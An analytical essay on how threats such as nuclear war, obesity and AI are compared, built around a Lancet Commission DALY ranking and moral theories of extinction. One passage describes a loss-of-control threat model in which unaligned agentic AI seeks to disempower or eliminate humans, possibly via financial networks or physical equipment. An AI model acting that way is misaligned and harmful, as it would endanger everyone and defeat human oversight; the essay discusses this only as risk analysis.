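Governments have to divide money and attention among many threats, which is easier if they can measure a war, a famine and a chronic disease in the same unit. The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of 35 specialists in health, economics, security, governance and technology, attempted such a comparison and presented its findings in Berlin on 11 October 2026. Its co-chairs are Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington.

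AI seems to have been a late addition to the Commission's list of threats. When IHME (2022) announced the Commission, it listed pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, high body mass index and drug-resistant infections, and left room for other threats that might emerge. By 2026 the Commission had concluded that, of the threats on its list, only nuclear war and what it calls the malicious use of AI could cause human extinction before 2100.

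### What a DALY measures

The Commission's unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to early death, illness or disability. The total for any threat is

DALYs = *D* × *L* + *C* × *w* × *T*,

where *D* is the number of deaths and *L* is the average number of years each victim had left. *C* is the number of people who fall ill or are injured, *T* is how many years they live with the condition, and *w* is its severity, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death.

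Suppose a small war kills 1,000 people who each had 60 years left. The loss is 60,000 DALYs. Now suppose a poor diet gives 100,000 people a mild illness with a severity weight of 0.03 for 20 years. That loss is also 60,000 DALYs, although nobody has died. Many people would say the war is worse. They can argue for different severity weights, but without some exchange rate between death and illness, nobody could compare war with obesity.

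According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the Commission modelled a plausible best future and a plausible worst future for each threat from 2025 to 2100, and took the difference between them. It calls the result "amenable" DALYs, meaning the losses that policy could still prevent. A disease that causes 5 billion DALYs in the worst future and 2 billion in the best counts for 3 billion, while one that causes 5 billion in both counts for nothing. This is a sensible measure for a health minister with a budget to spend, but it can give a very dangerous threat a low figure if action would prevent little of the harm.

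### How 17 threats got onto the list

The Commission started with hundreds of possible threats and classed 17 as catastrophic. Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) gives the three conditions a threat had to meet: it could cause at least 1 billion disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) by 2100, there are enough data to model it, and governments have enough room to act on it. A billion DALYs is about twice the toll of COVID-19.

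Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026) reports that the Commission left out coronary heart disease and several cancers because they already receive a lot of attention and money. The Commission also left out asteroid strikes and supervolcano eruptions because they are very unlikely this century and people can do little about them.

AI and nuclear war fit the condition about data poorly. El Espectador's *De la obesidad a una guerra nuclear* explains that there is too little history to build a statistical model of either, so the Commission relied on expert judgement. According to Infobae, a threat could also qualify for the list by having the potential to cause extinction, which would explain why the Commission included both. Before the launch, *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, an introduction to an interview with Murray by the Washington think tank CSIS, called malicious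 AI a "wildcard".

The Commission was stricter with mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the Commission left it out, despite fears that it could cause extinction, because nobody has made it yet and it is too early to estimate the danger numerically. Nobody has made a superintelligence that escapes human control either. The Commission could reply that people can already misuse AI, and that forecasters had already estimated the risk of extinction from it. But forecasters may have studied AI more than mirror life because it gets more attention, and having their estimates doesn't mean we understand the event itself any better.

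The table shows the losses that the Commission thinks policy could prevent by 2100. The ranges come from *Dall’obesità alla guerra nucleare*, an article on the Italian blog beppegrillo.it.

| Threat | Preventable loss (billion DALYs) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity, poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 | 19.5–26.9 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 | 12.2–22.8 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 | 6.47–28.8 |
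| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 | 0–15.6 |
| Nuclear conflict and famine | 9.35 | 0–24.5 |
| Poor mental health | 9.35 | 6.34–13 |
| Unhealthy ageing | 8.26 | 6.38–10.6 |
| Climate change | 1.89 | |
| Conventional conflict | over 1 | |
| Natural pandemics | over 1 | |

The other seven threats are air pollution, drug-resistant infections, child malnutrition, high blood pressure, smoking, heavy drinking and cuts in health aid. The last two rows of the table say "over 1" because a threat had to exceed 1 to be listed. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* describes the losses from natural pandemics and from obesity as about the same as the loss from AI, but the loss from obesity is more than twice as large.

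The climate figure compares warming of about 1.8 °C with 4.4 °C. It includes direct effects such as extreme heat and air pollution but leaves out much of the harm from drought, lost harvests and displacement, so it is probably too low.

### Why 133 million deaths is not the toll of a nuclear war

The Commission estimates that preventing nuclear conflict could save about 133 million lives by 2100, or under 2% of humanity. Xia and colleagues found that a large nuclear war could leave more than 5 billion people without food. The gap would make sense if the Commission multiplied the toll of a war by its probability, but press accounts disagree on whether it did. Infobae says the Commission did not compare the probabilities of the threats, whereas Europa Press says the nuclear and AI figures account for both impact and likelihood.

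A rough calculation supports Europa Press. A person of average age, in their early thirties, has about 55 years left by the life tables that DALY calculations generally use. If 5.3 billion people starved, the loss would be

5.3 billion × 55 ≈ 290 billion DALYs.

That is more than the 246 billion DALYs that, according to Dockrill, the Commission expects from all disease and injury in the world between 2025 and 2100. The nuclear figure in the table is about 3% of it. Human extinction would cause around 440 billion DALYs on the same basis, and the AI figure is about 2.4% of that. The Commission must have allowed for the high chance that each event never happens, or both figures would be much larger.

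Since the Commission compares the worst future with the best, the figure probably depends on how much policy could change that chance. For example, if the risk of the largest famine were 4.2% in the worst future and 1% in the best, the difference would be 3.2% of 290 billion, or about 9.3 billion. These percentages are invented, and many other combinations of smaller and larger wars would give the same result.

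The nuclear figure is therefore an average over many possible futures and may not match any of them. In most there is no nuclear war and the loss is zero, but in a few the loss is hundreds of billions of DALYs. Poor mental health has the same figure in the table, 9.35 billion DALYs, but that loss builds up every year in every country and is almost certain to be roughly that large. A government that prepares only for the average will be fairly well prepared for mental illness but very badly prepared for a nuclear winter.

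The ranges don't solve this problem. The top of the nuclear range, 24.5 billion DALYs, corresponds to about 400 million deaths, far short of the worst case. So the range probably reflects the Commission's uncertainty about the average rather than the spread of possible outcomes.

The regional split depends less on the exact total. The Commission estimates that sub-Saharan Africa, which has no nuclear weapons, would bear almost a third of the loss (2.97 billion of 9.35 billion DALYs), beppegrillo.it reports. Most of the region's loss would come from hunger after wars fought elsewhere.

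Conventional war could reach the threshold of 1 billion DALYs without any war between great powers. If organised violence kept killing about 244,600 people a year, as it did in 2025, it would kill around 18 million over 75 years, and those deaths alone would amount to about 1 billion DALYs. A second war as deadly as the Second World War, with 73 million deaths, would cause about 4 billion. Even if such a war were certain, it would count for less than half as much on this scale as the Commission's average for malicious AI, though this comparison depends entirely on the probabilities behind the AI figure.

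### Where the AI figure comes from

Anderson (*Is The World Ending?*, 2026) traces those probabilities to the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Commission does not name in its report. The Commission acknowledged that its forecasters disagreed widely.

The table below multiplies each forecast by 440 billion DALYs, roughly the number extinction would cause, to show how much that disagreement matters. The last row uses an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Anderson reports that in September 2026 Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next ten years at more than 10%.

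| Forecast | Chance of extinction from AI | Expected loss (billion DALYs) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.4% by 2100 | 1.8 |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 3% by 2100 | 13 |
| Hubinger, 2026 | over 10% within ten years | over 44 |

The Commission's 10.4 billion falls between the first two rows. AI would be about level with climate change using the superforecasters' estimate, and nearly twice as large as obesity using Hubinger's. These totals are not exact substitutes for the Commission's figure, because they cover the whole risk of extinction and leave out disasters that kill fewer people, while the Commission counts only the part of the risk that policy could remove. AI's rank therefore depends mostly on whose estimate is used. The obesity figure does not depend on such a choice, because researchers can count the people with obesity and follow what happens to them.

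The tournament's forecasts also predate the release of ChatGPT, so the Commission has good reason to ask for new ones. The regular monitor of the threats that it plans to set up with *The Lancet* would be a natural place to do so.

The Commission's figure for "malicious use" covers more than people using AI to do harm. Infobae lists three routes to disaster: AI that helps someone create a pathogen or biological weapon, failures that spread through hospitals and other essential services that depend on AI, and autonomous agents whose goals drift away from what their designers intended. The report, as quoted by Common Dreams, describes the last route as "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence". Such systems might seek to disempower or eliminate humans as a step towards some other goal, especially if they gained access to financial networks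 or physical equipment.

The 10.4 billion DALYs cover loss of control as well as misuse, and the tournament's question was also about extinction from AI in general. But the figure does not divide the risk between loss of control and misuse, which limits its use. Locking down laboratories that make DNA to order would help against a terrorist with an AI assistant, but much less against a superintelligence with many other options. A government that wants to fund the prevention of AI catastrophes needs to know which of these it is paying to prevent.

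AI also appears in more than one row. The Commission lists AI deploying nuclear weapons as one way a nuclear conflict could start, and it lists autonomous nuclear weapons as a malicious use of AI, so the same war could count twice. Dockrill notes that the Commission calculated each threat separately, so the totals overlap and shouldn't be added together.

### What the scale leaves out

The Commission's count ends in 2100. The usual method counts all the years that someone who dies in 2099 could have expected to live, but not the lives of people who would otherwise have been born later. Extinction in 2099 would therefore look only moderately worse than a disaster that killed nine people in ten and left the rest to rebuild. How much those missing generations should count is a moral question that calculating DALYs cannot settle.

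DALY totals can also mislead when the size of the population changes. The Commission expects better education to reduce the burden of disease partly by slowing population growth. A smaller population has less illness to count, even if nobody's life gets better. Taken literally, the same reasoning would credit extinction with preventing all later disease. Nothing suggests that the Commission intends this, but researchers designed DALYs to guide spending in a world where people continue to exist, and they are a poor measure of the harm of extinction.

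Like a simple count of deaths, a scale based on disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) would hardly register lock-in. A peaceful loss of control, in which people lived comfortably but no longer decided anything important, would add few DALYs.

The list of threats covers only harm, though the Commission calls AI's potential to improve health "enormous", according to Common Dreams. For a choice about superintelligence, this is the list's most important gap. If AI reduced all ordinary disease and injury between now and 2100 by 5%, it would save about 12 billion DALYs, more than the figure for malicious AI. A reduction of just over 4% would be enough to offset that figure. Cures for a few major diseases could save that much, so anyone who accepted this scale as complete would have quite a strong argument for building advanced AI. But the argument would succeed mainly because the scale gives so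 little weight to extinction.

Infobae reports that the Commission warned readers against treating its figures as a ranking, and CNN quotes an editorial in *The Lancet* which says that the aim is to encourage action, not to rank the threats. This caution is right, though a common unit makes ranking very tempting. The Commission itself ranks obesity and related risks first in 154 of the 204 countries and territories it studied, which is defensible among threats with similar evidence. Placing AI fourth and nuclear war fifth would be much harder to defend, because the range for each starts at zero and the two ranges overlap almost completely.

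### The British risk register

Governments that plan for emergencies often use a grid instead of a single unit. The best-known example is the National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment by the British government. For each danger, officials and outside experts write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they think plausible. They then score its likelihood and impact, each from 1 to 5. The impact score combines deaths and injuries with economic costs, damage to essential services and other effects on Britain.

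The likelihood score covers a short period, generally five years or less, and its bands range from below 0.2% to above 25%. Pandemics score near the top on both scales, with a likelihood between 5% and 25% and a "catastrophic" impact. War is split into several scenarios, including an attack on a NATO ally and a nuclear miscalculation between other countries. The government treats AI mainly as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-running pressure that makes many emergencies more likely, and assesses it separately from the grid.

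A loss of control over AI would fit the grid badly. The AI specialists' 3% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the 78 years from the tournament, is just under 0.2% in any five years, which falls in the lowest band. The impact of extinction would fall in the top band, but that band has no upper limit, so the grid cannot distinguish extinction from a pandemic that kills a small share of the population. The scenario might not be on the grid at all, since a reasonable worst case excludes extremes by design.

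These faults are not serious for the register's main purpose, because hospitals and fire services need to know roughly how many casualties to prepare for, and hospitals cannot prepare for extinction. But records of past wars show that the largest few account for most of the deaths. A method that leaves out the most extreme cases will therefore understate the total danger of war and of anything else that follows this pattern.

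### RAND's assessment for the United States

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 ordered the government to assess dangers to human civilisation. RAND (2024) carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security, which covers six threats: AI, asteroids and comets, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics (natural or engineered) and supervolcanoes.

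For each threat, RAND summarises what causes the risk, how uncertain it is and whether it is likely to change in the next decade. It estimates likelihood and consequences only "where feasible", so the six threats need not share a scale. Geologists can use rock deposits to estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. Readers can compare the quality of the evidence, which is often hard to see in the Lancet Commission's single column of numbers, but they cannot calculate which threat is greatest.

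RAND's assessment lists AI and nuclear war as separate threats and does not include obesity or smoking. It also includes asteroids and supervolcanoes, which the Lancet Commission leaves out, because the law behind RAND's assessment covers threats to civilisation, while the Commission examined what policy could achieve by 2100. The Commission includes conventional war, which is not among RAND's six threats.

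Other lists include AI as part of war. The *Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026* gives each risk a short overview and an essay by scientists or other experts, but it doesn't use a common measure. Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025) says the report's five threats include weapons of mass destruction and the use of AI in military decisions. Under that definition, an AI that helped a general choose targets would count as a catastrophic risk, but one that escaped from a company's laboratory would not. How threats are defined can therefore determine much of the comparison before anyone estimates a probability.

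### Opinion surveys and the Doomsday Clock

For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 experts and leaders from business, government, universities and civil society to rate the severity of 33 risks over the next two years and the next ten. They also chose the risk they thought most likely to cause a worldwide crisis in 2026. Conflict between countries through trade, sanctions and investment came first, with 18% of the answers, and armed conflict involving states came second, with 14%.

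Armed conflict ranked fifth for severity over two years but was outside the top ten over ten years. Harmful outcomes of AI rose from 30th over two years to fifth over ten. This resembles the superforecasters' answers in the 2022 tournament, where nuclear weapons were the greater danger in the near term and AI became more important later. The resemblance is loose because "harmful outcomes of AI" includes lost jobs and many other problems that don't kill people.

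A high position on the Forum's list is useful evidence that many respondents are worried, but it is easily mistaken for a measure of the threat itself. HIFA's *The Lancet Commission on rethinking misinformation, health, and human security* (2026) reproduces an argument from a separate Lancet commission, which cites the Forum's rankings of misinformation above armed conflict as evidence of how serious misinformation is. Respondents may well have believed that misinformation was the greater threat, but they did not have to estimate how many people either would harm, and nobody scored them on past answers. They also probably read the same newspapers, so a thousand of them may know much less than a thousand independent observers would.

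The Doomsday Clock relies on far fewer people. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* created it in 1947 to show how close humanity was to destroying itself, with midnight standing for catastrophe. A board of scientists and security experts now sets the clock after discussing nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and disruptive technologies such as AI. In January 2026 the board moved it from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. In 1991, at the end of the Cold War, it stood at 17 minutes.

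The Doomsday Clock combines all the dangers it covers into a single time, so it cannot show whether AI or nuclear war is the greater threat, though the board that sets it discusses each in a written statement. The board does not use a formula and has never defined how much risk a second represents, so the move from 17 minutes to 85 seconds to midnight does not mean that the danger is twelve times as great. A setting of 85 seconds is compatible with a yearly risk of nuclear war of either 0.1% or 2%.

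## How moral theories and the public weigh the outcomes

Some moral theories give more weight to the people a catastrophe would prevent from being born than to everyone now alive, and others give those future people no weight. The choice between these theories can affect the comparison more than any of the probabilities.

### Parfit's three cases

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. Almost everybody ranks peace best and extinction worst. Parfit expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the 99% war and extinction, but he believed the second difference is far greater.

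If only deaths count, most people are right that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity is greater than the difference between that war and extinction. In a world of 8 billion, the war kills 7.92 billion people, and extinction adds another 80 million. But Parfit pointed out that civilisation is only a few thousand years old, while the earth could stay habitable for at least another billion years. Most of human history may therefore lie ahead, and it could still happen if 1% of people survive.

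Bostrom once conservatively estimated that humanity could have 10¹⁶ future lives, more than a million times the present population. Rendall quotes a similar estimate, that a war killing everyone would be "something like a million times worse" than one killing 99%. He also mentions a much lower valuation by the American judge Richard Posner, who in 2004 put the cost of extinction "very conservatively" at $600 trillion, or less than $100,000 for each person alive at the time.

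Parfit's claim that going from the 99% war to extinction is worse than going from peace to the war holds only if survivors would have a better than even chance of rebuilding a lasting civilisation. This assumes that peace would certainly have led to one and that future people would vastly outnumber those alive today. If the chance of recovery is 90%, the war loses 10% of the expected future and extinction loses the other 90%, so the step to extinction is nine times as bad as the step to war. If the chance is 30%, the step to extinction is less than half as bad. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2022) quotes a warning that civilisation could withstand a few nuclear explosions but might fail after many.

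### How people judge the cases

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's cases to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 students at Oxford. They replaced "a nuclear war" with "a catastrophe" and lowered the deaths from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then judged whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third.

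Each participant saw one version, chosen at random. In addition to the plain version, one version made the victims zebras, and another had people become sterile instead of dying. A third reminded participants that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct. The last, utopian version described a future without war, crime or depression, and said humanity would eventually recover even if it lost 80% of its members. The Oxford students saw only the plain and utopian versions. The table shows how many people thought the step from 80% to 100% was the worse one.

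| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Most people answered as Parfit predicted. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people think mainly of the victims and neglect the long term. More people saw extinction as uniquely bad in the zebra and sterility versions, which made the immediate harm less vivid, although the rise for sterility in the American sample could be due to chance. Among people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, 24 of the 28 who answered the plain version thought the step to extinction was worse even without these changes.

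Half of the British participants who saw the reminder still disagreed with Parfit, even though it contained most of his argument. This suggests that they had not simply overlooked the future. Some may have doubted that the survivors would recover, because the reminder described recovery only as a possibility. Participants given the utopian version were told that recovery was certain, so the jump from 50% to 77% may be due partly to that certainty, not only to the better future. Participants who did well on a test of careful thinking agreed with Parfit slightly more often, which is weak evidence that reflection favours his view.

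### Three moral views

Two comparisons show how moral theories differ on who counts. The first is between a nuclear war that kills 79% of people, the share left without food in the largest scenario of Xia and colleagues, and an AI that kills everyone. The second is between extinction by AI and survival without control, in which people live but AI systems make every important decision.

On the total view, the best outcome has the greatest sum of wellbeing, counting people who might never be born. If the future would be long and mostly good, extinction is worse than the nuclear war by a factor of roughly one divided by the chance that the survivors never recover. If that chance is 5%, extinction is about 20 times as bad. Survival without control is far better than extinction as long as people's lives are good on the whole, since the sum doesn't depend on who is in charge. But the total view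 gives no special place to humans. Nobody knows whether AI systems that replaced humanity would be conscious, but if they were conscious and happy, their wellbeing would count too, and the loss might be small or even zero.

*Parfit's Puzzle* (Kitcher, 2000) describes a difficulty that Parfit found with the total view. Ten billion excellent lives, worth 100 units each, add up to 1 trillion. Two trillion lives that are barely worth living, at 1 unit each, add up to 2 trillion, so the second world is better on the total view. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Some defenders accept it and say that nobody can picture two trillion lives well enough to trust their reaction. Others point out that preferring survival to extinction requires only the weaker belief that a world of good lives is better than an empty one. But many people seem unsure even of that. Schubert and colleagues asked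 183 Americans whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, and the answers averaged 4.45 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4.

On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. Extinction is then only about 1.3 times as bad as the nuclear war, because it kills everyone rather than 79% of people. The war would be the greater danger if it were a third more likely than extinction. Most people now alive would be better off surviving without control than dying, though they would lose something they value. Bostrom's argument about life expectancy starts from a similar concern for people already alive.

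Large decisions change who will be born, which is a problem for person-affecting views. If a couple conceives a month later, they have a different child, and a policy that affects where people live and work soon changes who has children with whom. In *The Further Future*, Parfit imagined a community that chooses an energy policy that gives it a higher standard of living for two centuries but then leads to a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands. The victims would never have existed under the safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the choice made none of them worse off, but it still seems wrong.

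In *Climate Change, War, and the Non-Identity Problem*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan applies this problem to carbon emissions, which could cause billions of people to suffer or die early a century from now. He thinks no sane person doubts that we have moral reasons not to cause such harm. Building superintelligence would also change who is born, so on a strict person-affecting view, it would hardly matter if everyone in 2200 lived under a cruel regime, as long as their lives were at least barely worth living.

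Defenders can amend the view so that suffering counts against an outcome whoever the victims are, while the absence of happy people still doesn't count. The suffering of people alive in 2200 would then matter. But future suffering would always count against having a future and future happiness would never count in favour of it, so extinction starts to look like a way to avoid risk. Defenders would have to let happiness offset suffering to avoid that result, which would move them closer to the total view.

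Other people value humanity's continuation or achievements more than any sum of happiness. Parfit recognised that they could share his conclusion, because extinction would end science, the arts and progress towards a just world. Adams (1989), reviewing Parfit's book in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, suggested that ethics could start from a commitment to humanity's future as a project shared across generations. Ordinary opinion seems to include a similar view. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that people's most strongly endorsed reasons for thinking extinction bad included the loss of all human progress.

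People who hold this view will usually think extinction much worse than a war with survivors. The war would be nearly as bad only if it permanently ended organised learning and culture. They would disagree about a future in which humanity survives but loses control to AI. Humanity would continue, but if AI systems made all the discoveries and wrote all the best music, people might have little left to achieve.

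A critic can object that only individuals suffer, and that a species has no welfare of its own. If the survival of the species mattered enough, it could be right to let billions die to protect the last few thousand people who could carry it on. The natural reply is to treat survival of the species as one value among several. For example, the end of humanity might count as equal to 10 billion deaths, on top of the 8 billion people it would kill. Extinction would then be about three times as bad as the 6.3 billion deaths in the nuclear war, instead of a million times as bad. This avoids the extreme result, but nobody has a good way to choose the number.

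### Outcomes worse than extinction

A future full of suffering, or a cruel tyranny that never ended, could be worse than extinction, which leaves nobody to suffer. Technology might one day support far more minds than have ever lived, and for far longer, possibly including artificial minds that can feel pain. The worst futures could then contain more suffering than all of history.

Such futures could dominate the comparison even if they were unlikely. In an invented example, extinction has a value of 0 and a very good future has a value of 100. Superintelligence leads to the good future with a probability of 80%, to extinction with 15%, and to vast suffering with 5%. If the suffering has a value of −*S*, the expected value is

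0.8 × 100 − 0.05 × *S* = 80 − 0.05*S*.

If *S* is 100, the result is 75, and superintelligence looks excellent. If *S* is 2,000, the result is −20, and extinction would be better than the gamble. In the second case, turning the extinction outcomes into good ones would add 15 points, while turning the much less likely suffering outcomes into good ones would add 105. People who reason this way think safety work should concentrate on preventing the worst futures, even if that means doing somewhat less to prevent extinction.

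It is unclear whether futures with vast suffering are likely enough to matter. An AI could wipe out humanity just to get resources, but vast suffering requires someone to create or keep alive a huge number of beings in a bad state. Few goals seem to call for that. Such suffering could still result from cruelty, threats between powerful AI systems, or indifference. In factory farming, for example, indifference causes suffering on a large scale, although farmers only want cheap meat. These examples show that vast suffering is possible, but not how likely it is.

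It is also unclear how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. Imagine a future in which 1% of people live in torment and the other 99% live well. This future is good overall if fewer than 99 good lives can make up for one life of torment, and bad if it takes more. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for torment must call it bad. But today's world also contains people in torment, so that person seems to have to say that an empty world would be better. Most people reject that. They may still think that extreme suffering deserves extra weight, but find it hard to say how much.

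Permanent tyranny is easier to imagine because people have lived under temporary tyrannies. During the Cold War, some opponents of nuclear weapons argued that it was "better to be red than dead", meaning that Soviet rule would be better than nuclear war. McMahan (1986) thought this comparison too narrow because it ignored people in other countries, who might die in a war that was not about them, and, above all, future generations.

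McMahan's point makes extinction look worse than a tyranny that will end one day. Soviet rule over Eastern Europe collapsed only a few years after he wrote, and later generations have been alive to benefit. But if superintelligence made a tyranny permanent, future generations would suffer under it too.

Even a permanent tyranny need not be worse than extinction. Billions of people have lived under dictators, and most of them seem to have found life worth living. On the total view, a stable dictatorship with decent living conditions would be a poor future but much better than none. Extinction would be preferable only if the dictatorship made most lives worse than not existing. Someone who values self-government for its own sake might prefer extinction even if most lives under the dictatorship were worth living.

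### Small probabilities of enormous stakes

Expected value gives great weight to an enormous outcome even when it is very unlikely. If the future could contain 10¹⁶ lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves 10 million lives on average. A government that maximised expected value would choose this reduction over saving a million people from a famine for certain, even though doing so would almost certainly make no difference.

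Critics call it fanaticism to rank choices by expected value even when the probabilities are tiny. They worry that decisions will then depend on the wildest claims. If someone says that 10³⁰ lives are at stake, a one in 10²⁰ chance that they are right gives an expected value of 10 billion lives, which is more than the number of people now alive. Nobody can tell a probability of one in 10²⁰ from one in 10³⁰, so this kind of calculation can justify almost anything.

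Ignoring very small probabilities has problems of its own. A government that ignored all probabilities below one in a million would reject a safety measure that cut the risk of extinction by one in 2 million. If it rejected 10,000 such measures one at a time, it would give up a total reduction of 0.5 percentage points. Its decision would depend on whether officials considered the measures separately or as a package.

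A moral theory could set an upper limit on how much value any outcome can have. As the total approaches the limit, each additional life counts for less. Whether a city was worth saving might then depend on how many people had lived happily in ancient Egypt, which seems absurd.

Coleman and colleagues mention a third option, a precautionary rule that puts avoiding extinction above all ordinary goods. This makes the problem worse, because even a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction would outweigh any amount of poverty or disease. The rule also doesn't settle whether to build superintelligence if both choices carry some risk of extinction, because people would still have to compare the probabilities.

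The charge of fanaticism is a weaker objection to worries about AI than it first appears. The superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction is low, but it still amounts to about 30 million expected deaths among people now alive, which is serious even without counting 10¹⁶ future lives. The charge has more force against projects that would reduce the risk by only a tiny amount, and against arguments that depend on vast suffering of unknown probability.

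The public does not seem to weigh extinction risk by expected value. In Coleman and colleagues' 2022 American survey, the median participant put the chance of human extinction within a century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% before preventing it should be society's highest priority. In China the medians were 15% and 40%. In another experiment, the researchers first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. This lowered their median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but did not make them favor spending on extinction risks more than other participants did.

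After a 10- to 15-minute lesson on multiplying probabilities by stakes, participants gave preventing extinction no higher priority than an untrained group did. Their median estimate of the likelihood of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group. Arguments about numbers may have little effect on people's priorities. Or people may doubt that spending would achieve much, or feel that those who are suffering now have a stronger claim.

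### Yudkowsky's comparison with nuclear war

In a March 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international ban on large AI training runs, which countries would enforce by bombing a "rogue datacenter" if necessary. He wanted governments to treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and nuclear-armed allies to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that would make large training runs less likely.

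Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* put Yudkowsky's view more strongly than he did, since accepting a small risk of nuclear war to avoid a disaster is different from preferring the war to advanced AI. But his ranking does imply that some added risk of nuclear war is worth accepting, and how much can be calculated.

Let *q* be the probability of nuclear war that the policy adds, *f* the fraction of humanity the war would kill, and *r* the amount by which the policy lowers the risk of extinction by AI. With *N* people alive, the policy costs *q* × *f* × *N* lives on average and saves *r* × *N*. It therefore saves present lives on average only if

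*q* × *f* < *r*.

If the policy adds 5 percentage points to the risk of a war that kills 79% of people, it must lower the extinction risk by more than about 4 points to be worthwhile. Different moral views change this threshold. The table assumes the same war and 5-point increase. The 2% chance that the war leads to extinction is the ratio suggested by the superforecasters' estimates, but the other values, for later recovery, the worth of humanity's continuation and the benefits of AI, are invented.

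| What counts | Reduction in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|
| Present lives only | 4% |
| Present lives, plus benefits of AI that the ban gives up, worth 2% of those lives | 6% |
| Present lives, plus humanity's continuation, worth 10 billion lives, with a 2% chance that the war ends it | 1.8% |
| Total view, with a 2% chance that the war ends humanity's future | 0.1% |
| Total view, with a 20% chance that the war ends humanity's future | 1% |

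On the total view, present deaths almost disappear from the calculation. What matters is *k*, the chance that the nuclear war would itself cost humanity its future, and the condition becomes approximately

*q* × *k* < *r*.

The total view therefore favours Yudkowsky's ranking, but only if survivors of a nuclear war would probably recover. Someone whose main concern is vast suffering would instead judge a ban by how much it reduced the chance of the worst futures, and might support one even if it did not reduce the risk of extinction.

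Most of the argument over Yudkowsky's article was about the inputs. He thinks building superhuman AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. If the risk is above 50% and a ban would halve it, *r* is above 25%, and the ban passes every test in the table. If the superforecasters are right, *r* is at most 0.38%, so the ban can pass only the 0.1% test, and only if it removes more than about a quarter of the risk.

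One reader of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* on the forum LessWrong made a similar point. The reader wrote that nearly everyone would find the proposals deranged if the risk from AI were about 1%, but would want to ban the technology too if it were above 50%. The risk of war matters as much as the size of the AI risk. A policy that removed a 1% risk entirely would still save present lives on average if it added less than about 1.3 percentage points to the risk of the same nuclear war. The reader listed other drawbacks of a ban, such as slower progress against ageing and the danger of countries policing each other's computer chips.

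Vice objected that Yudkowsky asks people to fear a hypothetical danger from AI more than the nuclear war his remedy could cause. Neither disaster has happened, but scientists understand nuclear war better, so a cautious reader might trust estimates of *q* × *f* more than estimates of *r*.

People also tend to confuse *r* with the whole risk from AI. Suppose the risk is 10% and a ban has a 30% chance of working, because countries may refuse to sign it or may train systems in secret. Then *r* is only 3 points, which is below the 4-point line. *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023), a BusinessWorld column, agreed with Yudkowsky that six months would not be long enough to set up international rules. It compared AI with research on nuclear and biological weapons, whose dangers people also recognised early.

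But *q* should be the risk of war that the ban adds compared with doing nothing, and doing nothing might lead to a dangerous race. Yudkowsky's critics rarely adjust for this. If the ban brings 5 percentage points of war risk and a race would have brought 3, *q* is 2 points, and the required reduction falls from 4% to about 1.6%.

An average cannot show whether a government may impose such risks on other people. People in countries without data centres or nuclear weapons would starve after a war over a ban they had no part in. McMahan's complaint about the Cold War slogan also applies to them. Their governments might argue that a superintelligence would also endanger their citizens without their consent, so they have a claim to a say in both decisions.

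### How the public ranks AI beside nuclear war

When asked about likely causes of extinction, people name nuclear war far more often than AI. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American citizens in August 2025 to select up to three likely causes from a list. Of these, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% an asteroid and 16% AI. Republicans chose AI somewhat more often than Democrats, by 18% to 12%. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name three causes without giving them a list, which might favour familiar dangers. About 42% named nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and 9% named AI.

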